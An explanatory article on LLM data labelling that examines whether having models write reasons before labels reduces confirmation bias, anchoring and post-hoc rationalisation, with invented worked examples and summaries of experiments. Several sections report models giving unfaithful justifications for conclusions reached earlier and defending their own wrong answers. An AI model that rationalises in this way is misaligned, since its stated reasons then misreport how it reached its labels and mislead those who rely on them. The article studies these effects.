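# Generating reasons before labels to reduce confirmation bias in data labelled by language models

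## Labels, reasons and the order in which a model writes them

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning a category or score to each item in a collection, such as marking an email as spam or not spam, or grading an essay from 1 to 5. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work because they are faster and cheaper than human annotators. Labelling prompts often ask the model for a reason as well as a label. If the model writes the label first, it may then write reasons that justify that label regardless of the item's content. Asking for the reasons first is a simple way to try to prevent this.

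*Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement as two models. An annotator model turns raw data into annotations, and a task learner, often smaller, trains on them or otherwise uses them. The annotations can be categories, confidence scores, preferences between two texts, or rationales, which give reasons for a label. The task learner receives any bias in the annotator's labels and rationales as part of its data.

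Researchers also commonly use LLMs to label data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on LLM labelling in computational social science, on tasks such as sentiment, stance and hate speech. Of these, 85 recommended using LLMs as labellers, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did so without validating the model. When the team repeated 37 published labelling tasks with 18 models, even the best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. Subjective categories are a particular worry. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes to a prompt can shift labels, and that models do worse on hate speech and sarcasm, where surface cues mislead.

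### One comment, two outputs

Suppose a labelling guideline asks whether a comment is toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of the discussion. An invented comment under a news story about a city's buses reads, "Wow, another genius who has never ridden a bus explaining how buses should run." Careful human annotators could disagree about whether it is toxic. A model might give either of the following outputs, which are also invented.

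| | Label-first | Reason-first |
|---|---|---|
| Written first | Label: toxic | Reason: The tone is sarcastic and "genius" is a jab at the other person. The complaint is about lack of experience with buses. There is no slur or threat. |
| Written second | Reason: The comment mocks the other person's intelligence, and "another" extends the insult to everyone who shares their view. | Label: not toxic |

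Both rationales start from the same sarcasm. The label-first one depends on interpreting one word, "another", as an insult to a group, and it doesn't mention that there are no slurs or threats. A real model would often give the same label in either order, and a correct label can still come with a one-sided reason.

The order can matter because these models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute the probability of each token from everything before it, including their own earlier output. In the label-first column, the word "toxic" is therefore an input to the reason, but the reason cannot have influenced the label because the model had not written it yet. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, call this premature commitment and name output templates with a fixed sequence of fields as one cause. A template that puts the label field above the reason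 field is enough to cause it. Masked diffusion language models, which their paper also covers, are an exception. They revise all positions of a text in parallel, so the position of the label in the finished text does not determine when the model settles it.

### Two ways to split one probability

Write x for the item, y for the label and r for the rationale. The chain rule of probability splits the joint probability of label and rationale in two ways:

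P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

P(y, r | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

When a model writes the label first, it follows the top line, drawing a label and then reasons given that label. When it writes the reasons first, it follows the bottom line. The two products are equal for any true probability distribution, so a perfectly consistent model would produce each pair of label and rationale equally often in either order. Summing the bottom line over all possible rationales gives P(y | x), the probability of the label with no reasoning, so writing the reasons first would not change how often such a model chose each label.

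Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove more generally that the probability of a text is the same whichever order one predicts its tokens in. They then trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, some reading forwards, some backwards and some in a scrambled order. The forward and backward models nearly agreed, with correlations above 0.99. The forward models consistently predicted the text slightly better, by a gap that grew with model size, and the scrambled models were far worse than both.

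Each of those models learned a single order. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) tested both orders within the same model. They hid two neighbouring words and compared the joint probability from filling in the left word first with that from filling in the right word first. The two probabilities were inconsistent in every model they examined, and among autoregressive models, which write left to right, the larger ones were more inconsistent. Nothing in training forces the two probabilities to agree, and a freely chosen set of conditional probabilities need not fit any single joint distribution.

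These results show that the equality fails in practice, which is why output order affects the distribution of labels. They do not show how large the effect is in labelling, because they concern neighbouring words rather than a label and a paragraph of reasons. Order can matter even for a consistent model if the labelling system always takes the most probable next token instead of sampling, as many do. The model could then give different labels in the two orders, because the single most probable rationale may support a different label from the one that is most probable overall.

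### Ways a label can already be known

"The model already knows the label" can mean several things, and reason-first output deals with only one of them.

A gold label is one treated as correct, usually because experts or a majority of annotators chose it. When a dataset has gold labels but no reasons, its owner may put each label in the prompt and ask a model to supply the reason. The result is an answer-conditioned rationale. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, write the distribution of reasoning generated with the answer as P(R | Q, A) and without it as P(R | Q), where Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning. Moving the reason field to the top of the output does nothing here, because the prompt comes before both fields, so the remedy is to take the label out of the prompt.

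The model may instead have written the label itself, either at the top of the same response or in an earlier reply that it now has to explain. Putting the reason first prevents this, unless the reason opens with the label, as in "This comment is toxic because". Such openings may be common. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the correct final answer to a maths problem appeared in the first fifth of a model's reasoning. It appeared there 47.4% of the time when the prompt contained the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it, and 26.6% of the time when the model had only the problem. Some of those early mentions may be coincidence, since a number can appear in a calculation before it turns out to be the answer.

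Finally, the model may favour a label that appears nowhere in the text. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, add this prior belief, B, to the reason-first formula:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

B appears in both factors, so it can bias both the reasons and how the model uses them to pick an answer. Nobody can observe B directly, so Wan and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities the model gives each answer when it has to answer immediately. Writing the reasons first does not protect against this bias, because a model can implicitly settle on a conclusion early and build the justification afterwards, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) notes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such a conclusion a pre-committed answer. On some tasks, a simple classifier can identify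 it from the model's internal activations before the reasoning starts.

Generating the reasons before the label gives them a chance to influence it, but does not change B.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model labels the bus comment in two calls. One call writes a rationale, and a separate one, the verdict stage, reads the rationale and outputs the label. The model has a prior belief that the comment is toxic, and because of it 80% of the rationales it samples lean towards "toxic". The verdict stage answers "toxic" after 95% of the rationales that lean that way and after 10% of the others. Then

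P(toxic) = 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

With rationales split evenly it would be

P(toxic) = 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.525

In both cases, the verdict stage follows the rationale nearly every time, so an auditor who checked only whether labels match their reasons would find little wrong. The whole difference of 25.5 percentage points comes from which rationales the model wrote. Majority voting widens the gap. With five independent rationales per comment, "toxic" wins about 93% of the time in the tilted case and about 55% in the even one. If the prior belief also affects the verdict stage, so that it answers "toxic" after 30% of the rationales that lean the other way, the chance of a "toxic" label from a single sample in the tilted case rises from 78% to 82%.

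An 80% lean does not by itself show bias, because the comment may really be toxic and the rationales may reflect the evidence. One check uses the consistency condition from the two factorisations. Suppose the same model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.65 when asked for a bare label, but an average of 0.78 across its own rationales. If the model were consistent, the average would also be 0.65. A single gap of this kind is weak evidence of bias. A pattern across many comments, in which likely labels become likelier and unlikely ones less likely, is stronger evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this pattern by regressing the change in a model's stated belief on its starting belief. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, because a consistent reasoner's starting belief should not predict the direction of the change. The slope needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model whose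 quick answers are usually right but underconfident would also produce a positive slope by reasoning well.

### Confirmation bias, post-hoc rationalisation and anchoring

Writers on LLM labelling use these terms loosely, sometimes for the same observation. The differences matter because the remedies differ.

Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours an answer already held. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, contrasts weighing evidence to reach a conclusion with building a case for a conclusion already drawn. Lawyers build a case deliberately, but the psychological term usually refers to people who do so without noticing. Two of Nickerson's observations also apply to labelling. People who treated the evidence fairly before taking a position can become highly biased afterwards, which parallels the argument for having a model write its reasons before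 its label. People also tend to consider how well the evidence fits their favoured hypothesis but not how well it fits the alternative. For example, toxic comments can be sarcastic, but so can many harmless complaints, so sarcasm alone is weak evidence for the label "toxic". When applied to a language model, the term describes a pattern in the output and implies nothing about motives.

Post-hoc rationalisation means giving reasons for an answer that those reasons did not produce. The reasons can still be sensible and the answer correct. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* gives the example of a question so easy that the model could answer it in a single step, in which case any reasoning it writes plays no part in producing the answer. Post-hoc rationalisation reduces faithfulness, which Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines as how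 accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning. Sun distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can be unfaithful. Confirmation bias can also occur without post-hoc rationalisation, as in the worked example, where the rationales do drive the label but are still one-sided.

Anchoring is a shift in an estimate towards an earlier value, even an arbitrary one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 when it landed on 65. A person's own unfinished work can also be an anchor. Students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order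 gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. A label the model wrote one line earlier resembles the students' partial calculations more than the number on the wheel, because the model produced the label itself.

Anchoring can occur without any reasons or an earlier belief to confirm. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), for example, LLM judges (models used to score or compare texts) compared two summaries written by the same model. Tags attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to traditional machine learning. In the baseline set-up, the tags shifted between 0.29 and 0.51 of the judges' probability towards the verdict that the tags favoured, depending on the judge. Hiding the tags would remove that cue, but putting the reasons before the verdict would leave it in the prompt.

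### Where the two designs come from

The choice between explaining first and labelling first is older than LLM labelling. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added human explanations to a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither, and trained small neural networks in both orders. PredictAndExplain chose a label, then wrote an explanation with that label as its first word. ExplainThenPredict wrote an explanation from the sentence pair, and a separate network chose the label from that explanation alone. Sun expresses the same two designs as sampling orders, which match the two factorisations above.

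The models that explained first were somewhat less accurate at labelling but wrote correct explanations much more often. PredictAndExplain labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, against 81.59% and 81.71% for two versions of ExplainThenPredict. The team graded the explanations for the first 100 test items itself. Among items with a correct label, 34.68% of PredictAndExplain's explanations were correct, against 49.8% and 64.27% for the explain-first versions. These differences may not be due to order alone, because the team had tuned PredictAndExplain for label accuracy and the others for explanation quality, and only the best explain-first version had an attention mechanism.

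The second network also worked without the sentences, which can lose information. For example, "a woman is a person" correctly explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is no person in the park". Such cases were rare in this dataset, since a network that read only the human explanations recovered the right label 96.83% of the time. ExplainThenPredict wrote its reasons before its label, but it learned to write them from explanations by people who had been shown the gold label.

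## How staged labelling pipelines are built

Camburu and colleagues used one network to write explanations and another to assign labels. A developer can separate the same two steps with an LLM by making two calls. Each call starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the developer can withhold information from the labelling call by leaving it out of the prompt.

### Five designs

The table runs from the least separation to the most. In every row the model writes its reasons before its label.

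| Design | What the model sees when it picks the label | Influence this removes | Influence that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason field first, in one response | The whole prompt and the reason | The model's own written label, acting on the reason | Labels and cues in the prompt; prior belief, acting on both the reason and the label | One call; no information lost |
| Two calls in one conversation | The whole conversation | As above, plus the list of possible labels if the first prompt omits it | As above | Two calls; the second rereads everything |
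| Fresh verdict call | The item and the rationale | Labels, cues and stray text in the first prompt, acting directly on the label | The same text acting through the rationale; prior belief in both calls | Two calls; the model reads the item twice |
| Fresh verdict call to a different model | The item and the rationale | The first model's prior belief, acting directly on the label | The first model's prior belief, acting through the rationale; the second model's own prior belief | Two calls; two models to test |
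| Rationale-only verdict | The rationale | Anything in the item that the rationale leaves out | A one-sided rationale, with no item to check it against | Two calls, the second short; omitted evidence is gone |

Putting the reason field before the label requires nothing extra if the prompt already asks for a reason. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives a typical prompt for labelling hate speech. The plain version ends with a single [Prediction] field, and the reasoning version adds a [Reasoning] field above it. Both versions give the task and the possible labels at the top, so the model can still shape its reasons to fit a label without naming it.

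Splitting the response into two calls within one conversation is useful because the first prompt can leave out information and the rationale can be inspected before the label is requested. The split itself adds little, since a model that receives its own rationale and then a request for a label is working from nearly the same text as if it had written both at once. The pipeline must also ask for the rationale before the label. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), the model first classified an argument as for, against or neither, and a second prompt in the same conversation then asked how certain it was. A pipeline that used this second prompt to ask for reasons would still be label-first.

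A fresh verdict call starts a new context. If the first prompt contained, say, a draft label from an older dataset, the verdict stage can't see it, although the rationale may already reflect it. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to identify fallacies. The model first writes texts about the passage, including a counterargument, an explanation and an account of the writer's goal. It then picks the label

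ŷ = argmax over l in L of p(l | x, Q_all, Rank(Q_all))

where x is the passage, L the set of labels, Q_all the generated texts and Rank their order by confidence score. Because x is still in the formula, the model can follow its first impression of the passage and ignore the texts.

Sending the verdict call to a different model helps only if the two models have different prior beliefs, and models trained on similar data may have the same ones. Even if their beliefs differ, the gain may be small. In the earlier worked example, a verdict model without the prior belief would lower the share of "toxic" labels only from 82% to 78%, because it would still receive the one-sided rationales.

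When the verdict stage receives only the rationale, the item can't directly affect the label. If a comment is tagged with its author's political party and the rationale doesn't reflect the tag, the tag can't affect the verdict. But the verdict stage loses any information the rationale omits, as with "a woman is a person" in the e-SNLI example. It also can't detect when the rationale omits a comment's most insulting phrase.

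It may not add much judgement of its own, either. *READER* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that produces a rationale with each verdict. As a check, the researchers gave only the rationales to a separate, simple classifier. It predicted the detector's verdicts well, even after they removed the words "AI" and "human". A verdict stage reading such rationales would mostly repeat a decision from the first call. This matters less if the first call collects evidence without arguing for anything, as in the locked notes from which LLM judges score summaries in *Faithful or Fabricated?*

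### One comment through separate calls

The prompts and outputs in this example are invented. They take the bus comment through a fresh verdict call. The first prompt could read:

> Here is a comment posted under a news story about a city's buses: "Wow, another genius who has never ridden a bus explaining how buses should run." List the phrases that could affect whether other people feel welcome in the discussion. Give a hostile and a harmless reading of each. Do not make an overall judgement.

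The prompt describes the criterion, because the model needs to know what evidence to collect, but it doesn't contain the word "toxic" or a list of labels. A capable model may guess the purpose anyway. Suppose it returns these notes:

| Phrase | Hostile reading | Harmless reading |
|---|---|---|
| "another genius" | Mocks the other person's intelligence | Everyday sarcasm, with no slur or threat |
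| "who has never ridden a bus" | Implies that the other person has no right to an opinion | Points out a relevant lack of experience |

A short program then checks that each phrase occurs word for word in the comment, which catches invented quotations. If the notes pass, the program copies them into a second prompt, below the comment:

> A comment is toxic if it is rude enough to drive people out of the discussion. Below are a comment and some notes on it. The notes may be incomplete or wrong. Answer with one of: toxic, not toxic, unclear.

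The model answers "not toxic", and the program stores that label with the notes. If the answer is not one of the three options, the program can repeat the call once and then send the comment to a person.

A program can read the model's answer more easily if the model has to follow a fixed format. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, point out that a model asked for a score may reply "two" or "this conversation scores a 2". They recommend structured output, which forces the response into named fields of a set type. In a staged pipeline, the verdict call needs only a label field, so field order is not an issue. For a single free-text response, a fixed last line is simpler. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) uses prompts that require the model to end with "The answer is x", so a program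 can read the label from that line.

The first call may disobey and finish with "Overall, this comment is toxic." The program can search for label words and their synonyms, but each way of dealing with a match has a drawback. Deleting the sentence keeps the rest of the notes, which may lean the same way, as the *READER* test suggests. Discarding the rationale and sampling another can change the balance of the sample. Suppose 80% of rationales lean towards "toxic", and 25% of those name the label, against 5% of the others. After the program discards every rationale that names a label, the share leaning towards "toxic" is

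(0.80 × 0.75) / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.76

The drop from 80% to 76% is unrelated to the comment. A developer should therefore record how many rationales the filter removes and which label each one named.

A rationale written in a single response has to reach a label at some point. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) asked for the judgement in the final sentence. The team discarded rationales whose judgement contradicted the dataset's label and rewrote by hand the few that referred to a "given label". A pipeline can also constrain the form of the reasons in advance, as the two-column notes do here and as the outlines of Peng and colleagues do for training data.

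A developer can undo the staging by tidying its output. The notes may read awkwardly beside the final label, so the developer might ask the model for a cleaner explanation that includes both. The model would generate that explanation with the label in its input, and a later model would then train on an answer-conditioned rationale.

### Making the case for every label

None of the five designs stops a prior belief from producing a one-sided rationale. Two-sided designs try to prevent this by asking for the best case for every label before the model chooses one. For the bus comment, one call would argue for "toxic", another for "not toxic", and the verdict stage would read both. Wang and colleagues had already published a method in 2022, included in Tan and colleagues' survey, that prompted a model for a separate rationale for each answer choice.

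This design produces a case for every label, but the cases may not be equally good. A model biased towards "toxic" may produce a stronger case for that label. Even when a comment is plainly harmless, the model still has to produce a case for "toxic", which may sound more convincing than it should. The order of the cases in the verdict prompt may also affect the result, so a careful developer would try both orders. The design needs one call per label plus one for the verdict, so a two-label task takes three calls and a five-point scale takes six.

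Showing the model an earlier score can also undermine the design. *Acting Flatterers via LLMs Sycophancy* (2026) generates opposing reasons to help detect clickbait headlines. Its re-scoring prompt contains the headline, an agreeing or disagreeing reason, and the headline's initial score, which could anchor the new score. If a reason doesn't move the score enough, the model writes another. This selects reasons by how much they move the score rather than by how accurate they are.

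Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, use opposing questions as a test instead. A guardrail is a filter that checks users' prompts before a chatbot answers them. Islam and Surdeanu had three datasets of prompts with gold labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and wanted to train a small model to highlight the words that justified each label. The datasets did not mark those words, so they used GPT-4o-mini to find them. For every prompt, they asked it two questions in separate calls:

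- Why is the prompt considered safe, and which words show this?
- Why is the prompt considered unsafe, and which words show this?

One of the two questions always had a false premise, which the model could reject because the reply format had true-or-false fields for "safe" and "unsafe". Islam and Surdeanu kept an explanation only if the model accepted the true premise and rejected the false one. They then highlighted the words common to both replies. If the model failed either question, the prompt kept its gold label but got no highlighted words.

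One example prompt is "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data". When asked why this was safe, the model replied that it was unsafe and listed "hack into" and "steal personal data". When asked why it was unsafe, the model agreed and listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The final explanation listed "hack" and "steal personal data".

The procedure produced explanations for 65.7%, 66.7% and 85.8% of the prompts in the three datasets. A human expert then marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each test set. The expert's choices agreed moderately with the model's, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.44. Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone".

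Here the gold label filters finished replies and doesn't affect how the questions are worded. But each reply still gives the label before the reasons, because the true-or-false fields come before the keywords and the justification. Passing the test shows that the model's verdict withstood a misleading question, but not that the listed words produced that verdict.

The filter probably also removes the harder prompts, where a model is easier to mislead. Islam and Surdeanu tested whether gaps in coverage matter by training on fewer explanations. On one dataset, the small model scored 73.9 out of 100 for finding the right words with explanations for 20% of prompts, and 76.6 with all the available explanations. But they chose the smaller subsets at random, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of losing the harder prompts in particular.

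### What current guidance and prompts do

OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend that LLM judges reason before they score. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* says that this "improves eval performance", though it gives no figures and its examples are older models such as o3 and GPT-4.1. Anthropic also advises discarding the reasoning afterwards. That suits grading, where only the score matters, but a developer who wants rationales as training data has to keep them.

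Several recent research prompts put the label before the reasons, sometimes contradicting the advice published with them. Fang and colleagues advise social scientists to have the model reason step by step before it gives the final label on a complex task. In their sample instructions, however, the model assigns a score in step 3 and explains it in step 4. Their Python and R code also lists the score field above a "reasoning" field, described as "The reasoning to justify the score". Structured-output systems commonly fill in fields in the order listed, so anyone who copies the code will probably get the label first unless they swap the two fields.

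The guide's running example, which scores how specific a student's study goal is from 0 to 2, shows how a format can change the order of reasons and label without anyone noticing. Without a schema, the model discussed five aspects of the conversation and then gave a score of 1. With the schema, it also gave a score of 1, but the score came first.

In that example, the model scored seven of ten test conversations one point too high. Revising the prompt raised Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, from 0.222 to 0.894. The revised instructions still put the score before the rationale, so field order was not the main problem. With a rubric this explicit, clear definitions may matter more than order.

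*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a label-first prompt to produce training data directly. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini receives a question and a candidate answer, with a warning not to trust the candidate "blindly". It returns "is_correct", "verified_answer" and "reason", in that order. The model therefore labels the candidate as correct or incorrect before it writes out the correct answer or gives a reason. Even if the reason came first, the candidate would still be in the prompt and could act as an anchor. The paper's judge prompt also puts the verdict before the reason.

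Other examples are easy to find, although they don't show how common the practice is:

- *BoRP* (2026) tells a judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score from it, but requires the output in the format "[Score] [Rationale]". The paper itself names this prompt "Score-then-Reason".
- *RPCBench* (2026), a test of how models handle false premises in requests for recommendations, has a judge format with each score above its reason.
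- *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) asks for all the scores in one block and all the explanations in a second.
- Raza and Raza, in *Large Vision Language Models as Algorithmic Reasoners for Multimodal Annotations*, collect a rationale, a confidence score and pointers to evidence with each label, and describe the reasoning as justifying the label.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their visible response, so a label that comes first in the response can still follow reasoning. In a sample grader from OpenAI, the prompt tells o4-mini to give only a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a separate setting controls how much the model reasons first. Models such as gpt-5-mini can work the same way. If the output format puts the label before the reason, the model generates hidden reasoning, then the label, then the visible reason. The label benefits from the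 hidden reasoning, but the model still writes the visible reason after it has seen the label, and the visible reason is usually the one stored in the dataset.

### Datasets that hide a label

Some recent projects hide labels, mostly from people, to avoid bias. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts help improve a codebook, the written guide that defines each label. Several LLMs first label a set of utterances. For each label, the researchers choose ten utterances to which at least one model gave that label, favouring a variety of competing labels. They then pool and shuffle all the chosen utterances, and don't show the experts which label each one was chosen for. An expert picks any label from the codebook and has to write a rationale. Hiding the models' labels keeps them from influencing the experts, but the experts still choose a label and explain it on the same screen, so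 they could write the rationale to defend their own choice.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses "dual-blind" annotation. Two people label each item without seeing the model's label or rationale. If both agree with the model, the item stays in the dataset. If not, anyone who disagreed sees the model's label and rationale and can change their mind. If everyone who disagreed now accepts that they were wrong, the item stays with the model's label. Otherwise, the researchers discard it. The first round tests the model fairly, but the second can only move people towards the model's label, since no item enters the dataset with a different one. A persuasive but mistaken rationale could therefore add errors that the procedure has no way to correct.

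Neither project separates a model's rationale from its own label. When gold labels exist, a developer can at least keep them out of the prompt and use them afterwards to accept or reject what the model writes. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) reconstructs reasoning for human labels this way, using rejection sampling (generating candidates and keeping only those that meet a condition). *LIME-LLM* (2026) also keeps an item only if the model's label matches the gold one, but its model predicts the label first and then highlights the words that justify it. Filtering by gold label loses items that the model gets wrong, and it can't detect a poor rationale that happens to reach the right label.

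*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) showed the gold label to the models writing its rationales. To check whether this affected the rationales, the researchers had the same models write them without the label and compared the two sets. They were about 92% similar in meaning on two automatic measures. However, the comparison included only cases in which the model reached the gold label unaided, and a supplied label is most likely to change the reasoning when the model would have chosen a different one.

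### Three comparisons an evaluation could make

"Reasoning first works better" can refer to three different comparisons.

| Comparison | First version | Second version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons against no reasons | Label only | Reason, then label, in one response | Whether the model writes reasons |
| Reason-first against label-first | Reason, then label, in one response | Label, then reason, in one response | The order |
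| One call against separate calls | Reason, then label, in one response | Reason and label in separate calls | What the model sees when it picks the label |

The companies' advice is about the first comparison, between labelling with reasons and labelling without them. A gain from adding reasons may have nothing to do with confirmation bias, because writing out intermediate steps also helps a model work through a hard problem. The comparison also can't be used to judge the quality of the reasons, since only one version has them.

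For a model without hidden reasoning, the first two comparisons should give similar results for label accuracy, because a label-first model picks its label much as it would if the prompt asked for nothing else. With a reasoning model, the two comparisons can give different results, because hidden reasoning comes before the label in either order. Swapping the visible fields might then change few labels even if the reasoning is essential, and an evaluator who saw no effect of order could wrongly conclude that reasons don't matter. The swap might still change the visible reasons substantially, which an accuracy score wouldn't measure.

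A benefit from generating the reason first does not imply a further benefit from generating the reason and the label in separate calls. The reason-first order already keeps the label from influencing the reason, and separate calls mainly change what the verdict stage receives. If the remaining bias comes from one-sided reasons, splitting the calls may make no difference. If separate calls help, the cause may be incidental, such as shorter prompts or processing the item twice. Testing a version with two calls in one conversation would help to separate these incidental causes from the effect of withholding context, because it adds the extra call but still gives the verdict stage the full context.

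Extra stages don't reliably help in other labelling work. *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) used LLMs to find personal information in web traffic. One version did everything in a single stage, and the other first identified the types of information in a message and then extracted the values. The two-stage version matched or slightly beat the single-stage version on two of three sets of categories. On the third, it was better at identifying types but slightly worse at extracting values. Adding a final review by the same model did not consistently improve the results. The pipeline separated two labelling tasks rather than reasons from labels, so it is only indirect evidence about rationales.

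## Experiments that show or hide an answer or cue before the model judges

The case for separate calls depends on the assumption that an answer in the prompt changes what a model writes next. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same question with and without the answer. Some experiments show the model its own earlier answer, and others show it advice from another model or tags that name the source of a text. In most of these experiments the model gives little more than a verdict, so the results are better evidence about labels than about rationales.

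### Defending a first mistake

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied what ChatGPT and GPT-4 did after giving a wrong answer. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions: 500 on whether a number is prime, 500 on whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and 500 on whether a series of flights connects two cities. More than 95% of the time, the models gave the label first, starting with "yes" or "no" and then explaining. On average, ChatGPT answered 39.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly.

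The explanations for wrong answers contained false claims. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577. In a new session, without that answer in view, GPT-4 correctly said that 10,733 is not divisible by 3. In new sessions, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination snowballing when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further mistakes that it would otherwise avoid.

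The new session hid the first answer but also replaced a hard question with an easier one, so either change could have affected the results. The correct reply to a question about a false claim is also always "no", which makes any model that tends to answer "no" look more accurate than it is.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. On primes and flights, much of this gain probably comes from the extra steps, since Zhang and colleagues argue that a model cannot solve these questions in a single step. Some snowballing remained even when the reasoning came first. When GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, about 95% of its responses contained a false claim that followed from an earlier mistake and that GPT-4 could recognise as false when asked about it separately. An early mistake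 in the reasoning can commit a model to further false claims, much as an early label can.

### The same question with the first answer shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, kept the question the same and varied whether the model could see its own first answer. The experiment had four steps:

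1. The model received a question with two options, such as which of two latitudes is correct for a city, and replied with a letter. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each option.
2. A second prompt repeated the question and the model's reply. In the "shown" condition the reply was intact. In the "hidden" condition, "xx" replaced the letter.
3. The prompt reported the answer of another LLM and its accuracy, from 50% to 100%. This advice agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or was itself just "xx".
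4. The model gave a final answer, and could change its mind.

The researchers invented the other LLM, so they could set its answers and accuracy freely. Two display conditions, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels made 36 versions of each question. The main subject, Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in every version. Replacing the letter with "xx" removes the first answer, whereas people in a similar experiment would remember what they had chosen.

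Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. These averages combine very different situations.

| Advice | Changed its answer, first answer shown | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0% | Near 0% |
| None ("xx") | 0% | About 12% |
| Disagrees | 39.2% | 85.0% |

The row without advice is the cleanest comparison because only the visibility of the answer differs. When the answer was hidden, Gemma picked the other option about 12% of the time, a figure calculated from the overall average and the other two rows. In those cases it was answering again, with some randomness in its sampling and a slightly different prompt, rather than reconsidering. Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was visible.

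Keeping an answer can be reasonable, because Gemma's first answers to such questions were right about three-quarters of the time and random changes would usually make them worse. The change in its confidence is better evidence of an error. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this increase choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for favouring an option because one has chosen it.

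The effect also appeared in other models. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of hidden answers and 0.7% of visible ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 42.6% of hidden answers and 18.1% of visible ones overall. This suggests that reasoning before the response does not cancel the influence of an answer in the prompt, although the team could afford only 150 questions per version for this model. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the advice supported that answer than when the advice opposed it. The team concluded that the model could not follow advice and didn't analyse it further.

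In one follow-up experiment, Gemma had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right. The researchers then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was not simply copying whatever was shown. But it left an obviously wrong answer in place about a quarter of the time, averaged over the different kinds of advice.

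The other experiment used invented cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt. This is closer to labelling, where the evidence is usually given to the model rather than recalled from memory. Having the evidence in the prompt did not remove the bias. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The paper is inconsistent about whether this gap is smaller than the one for real cities.

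### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

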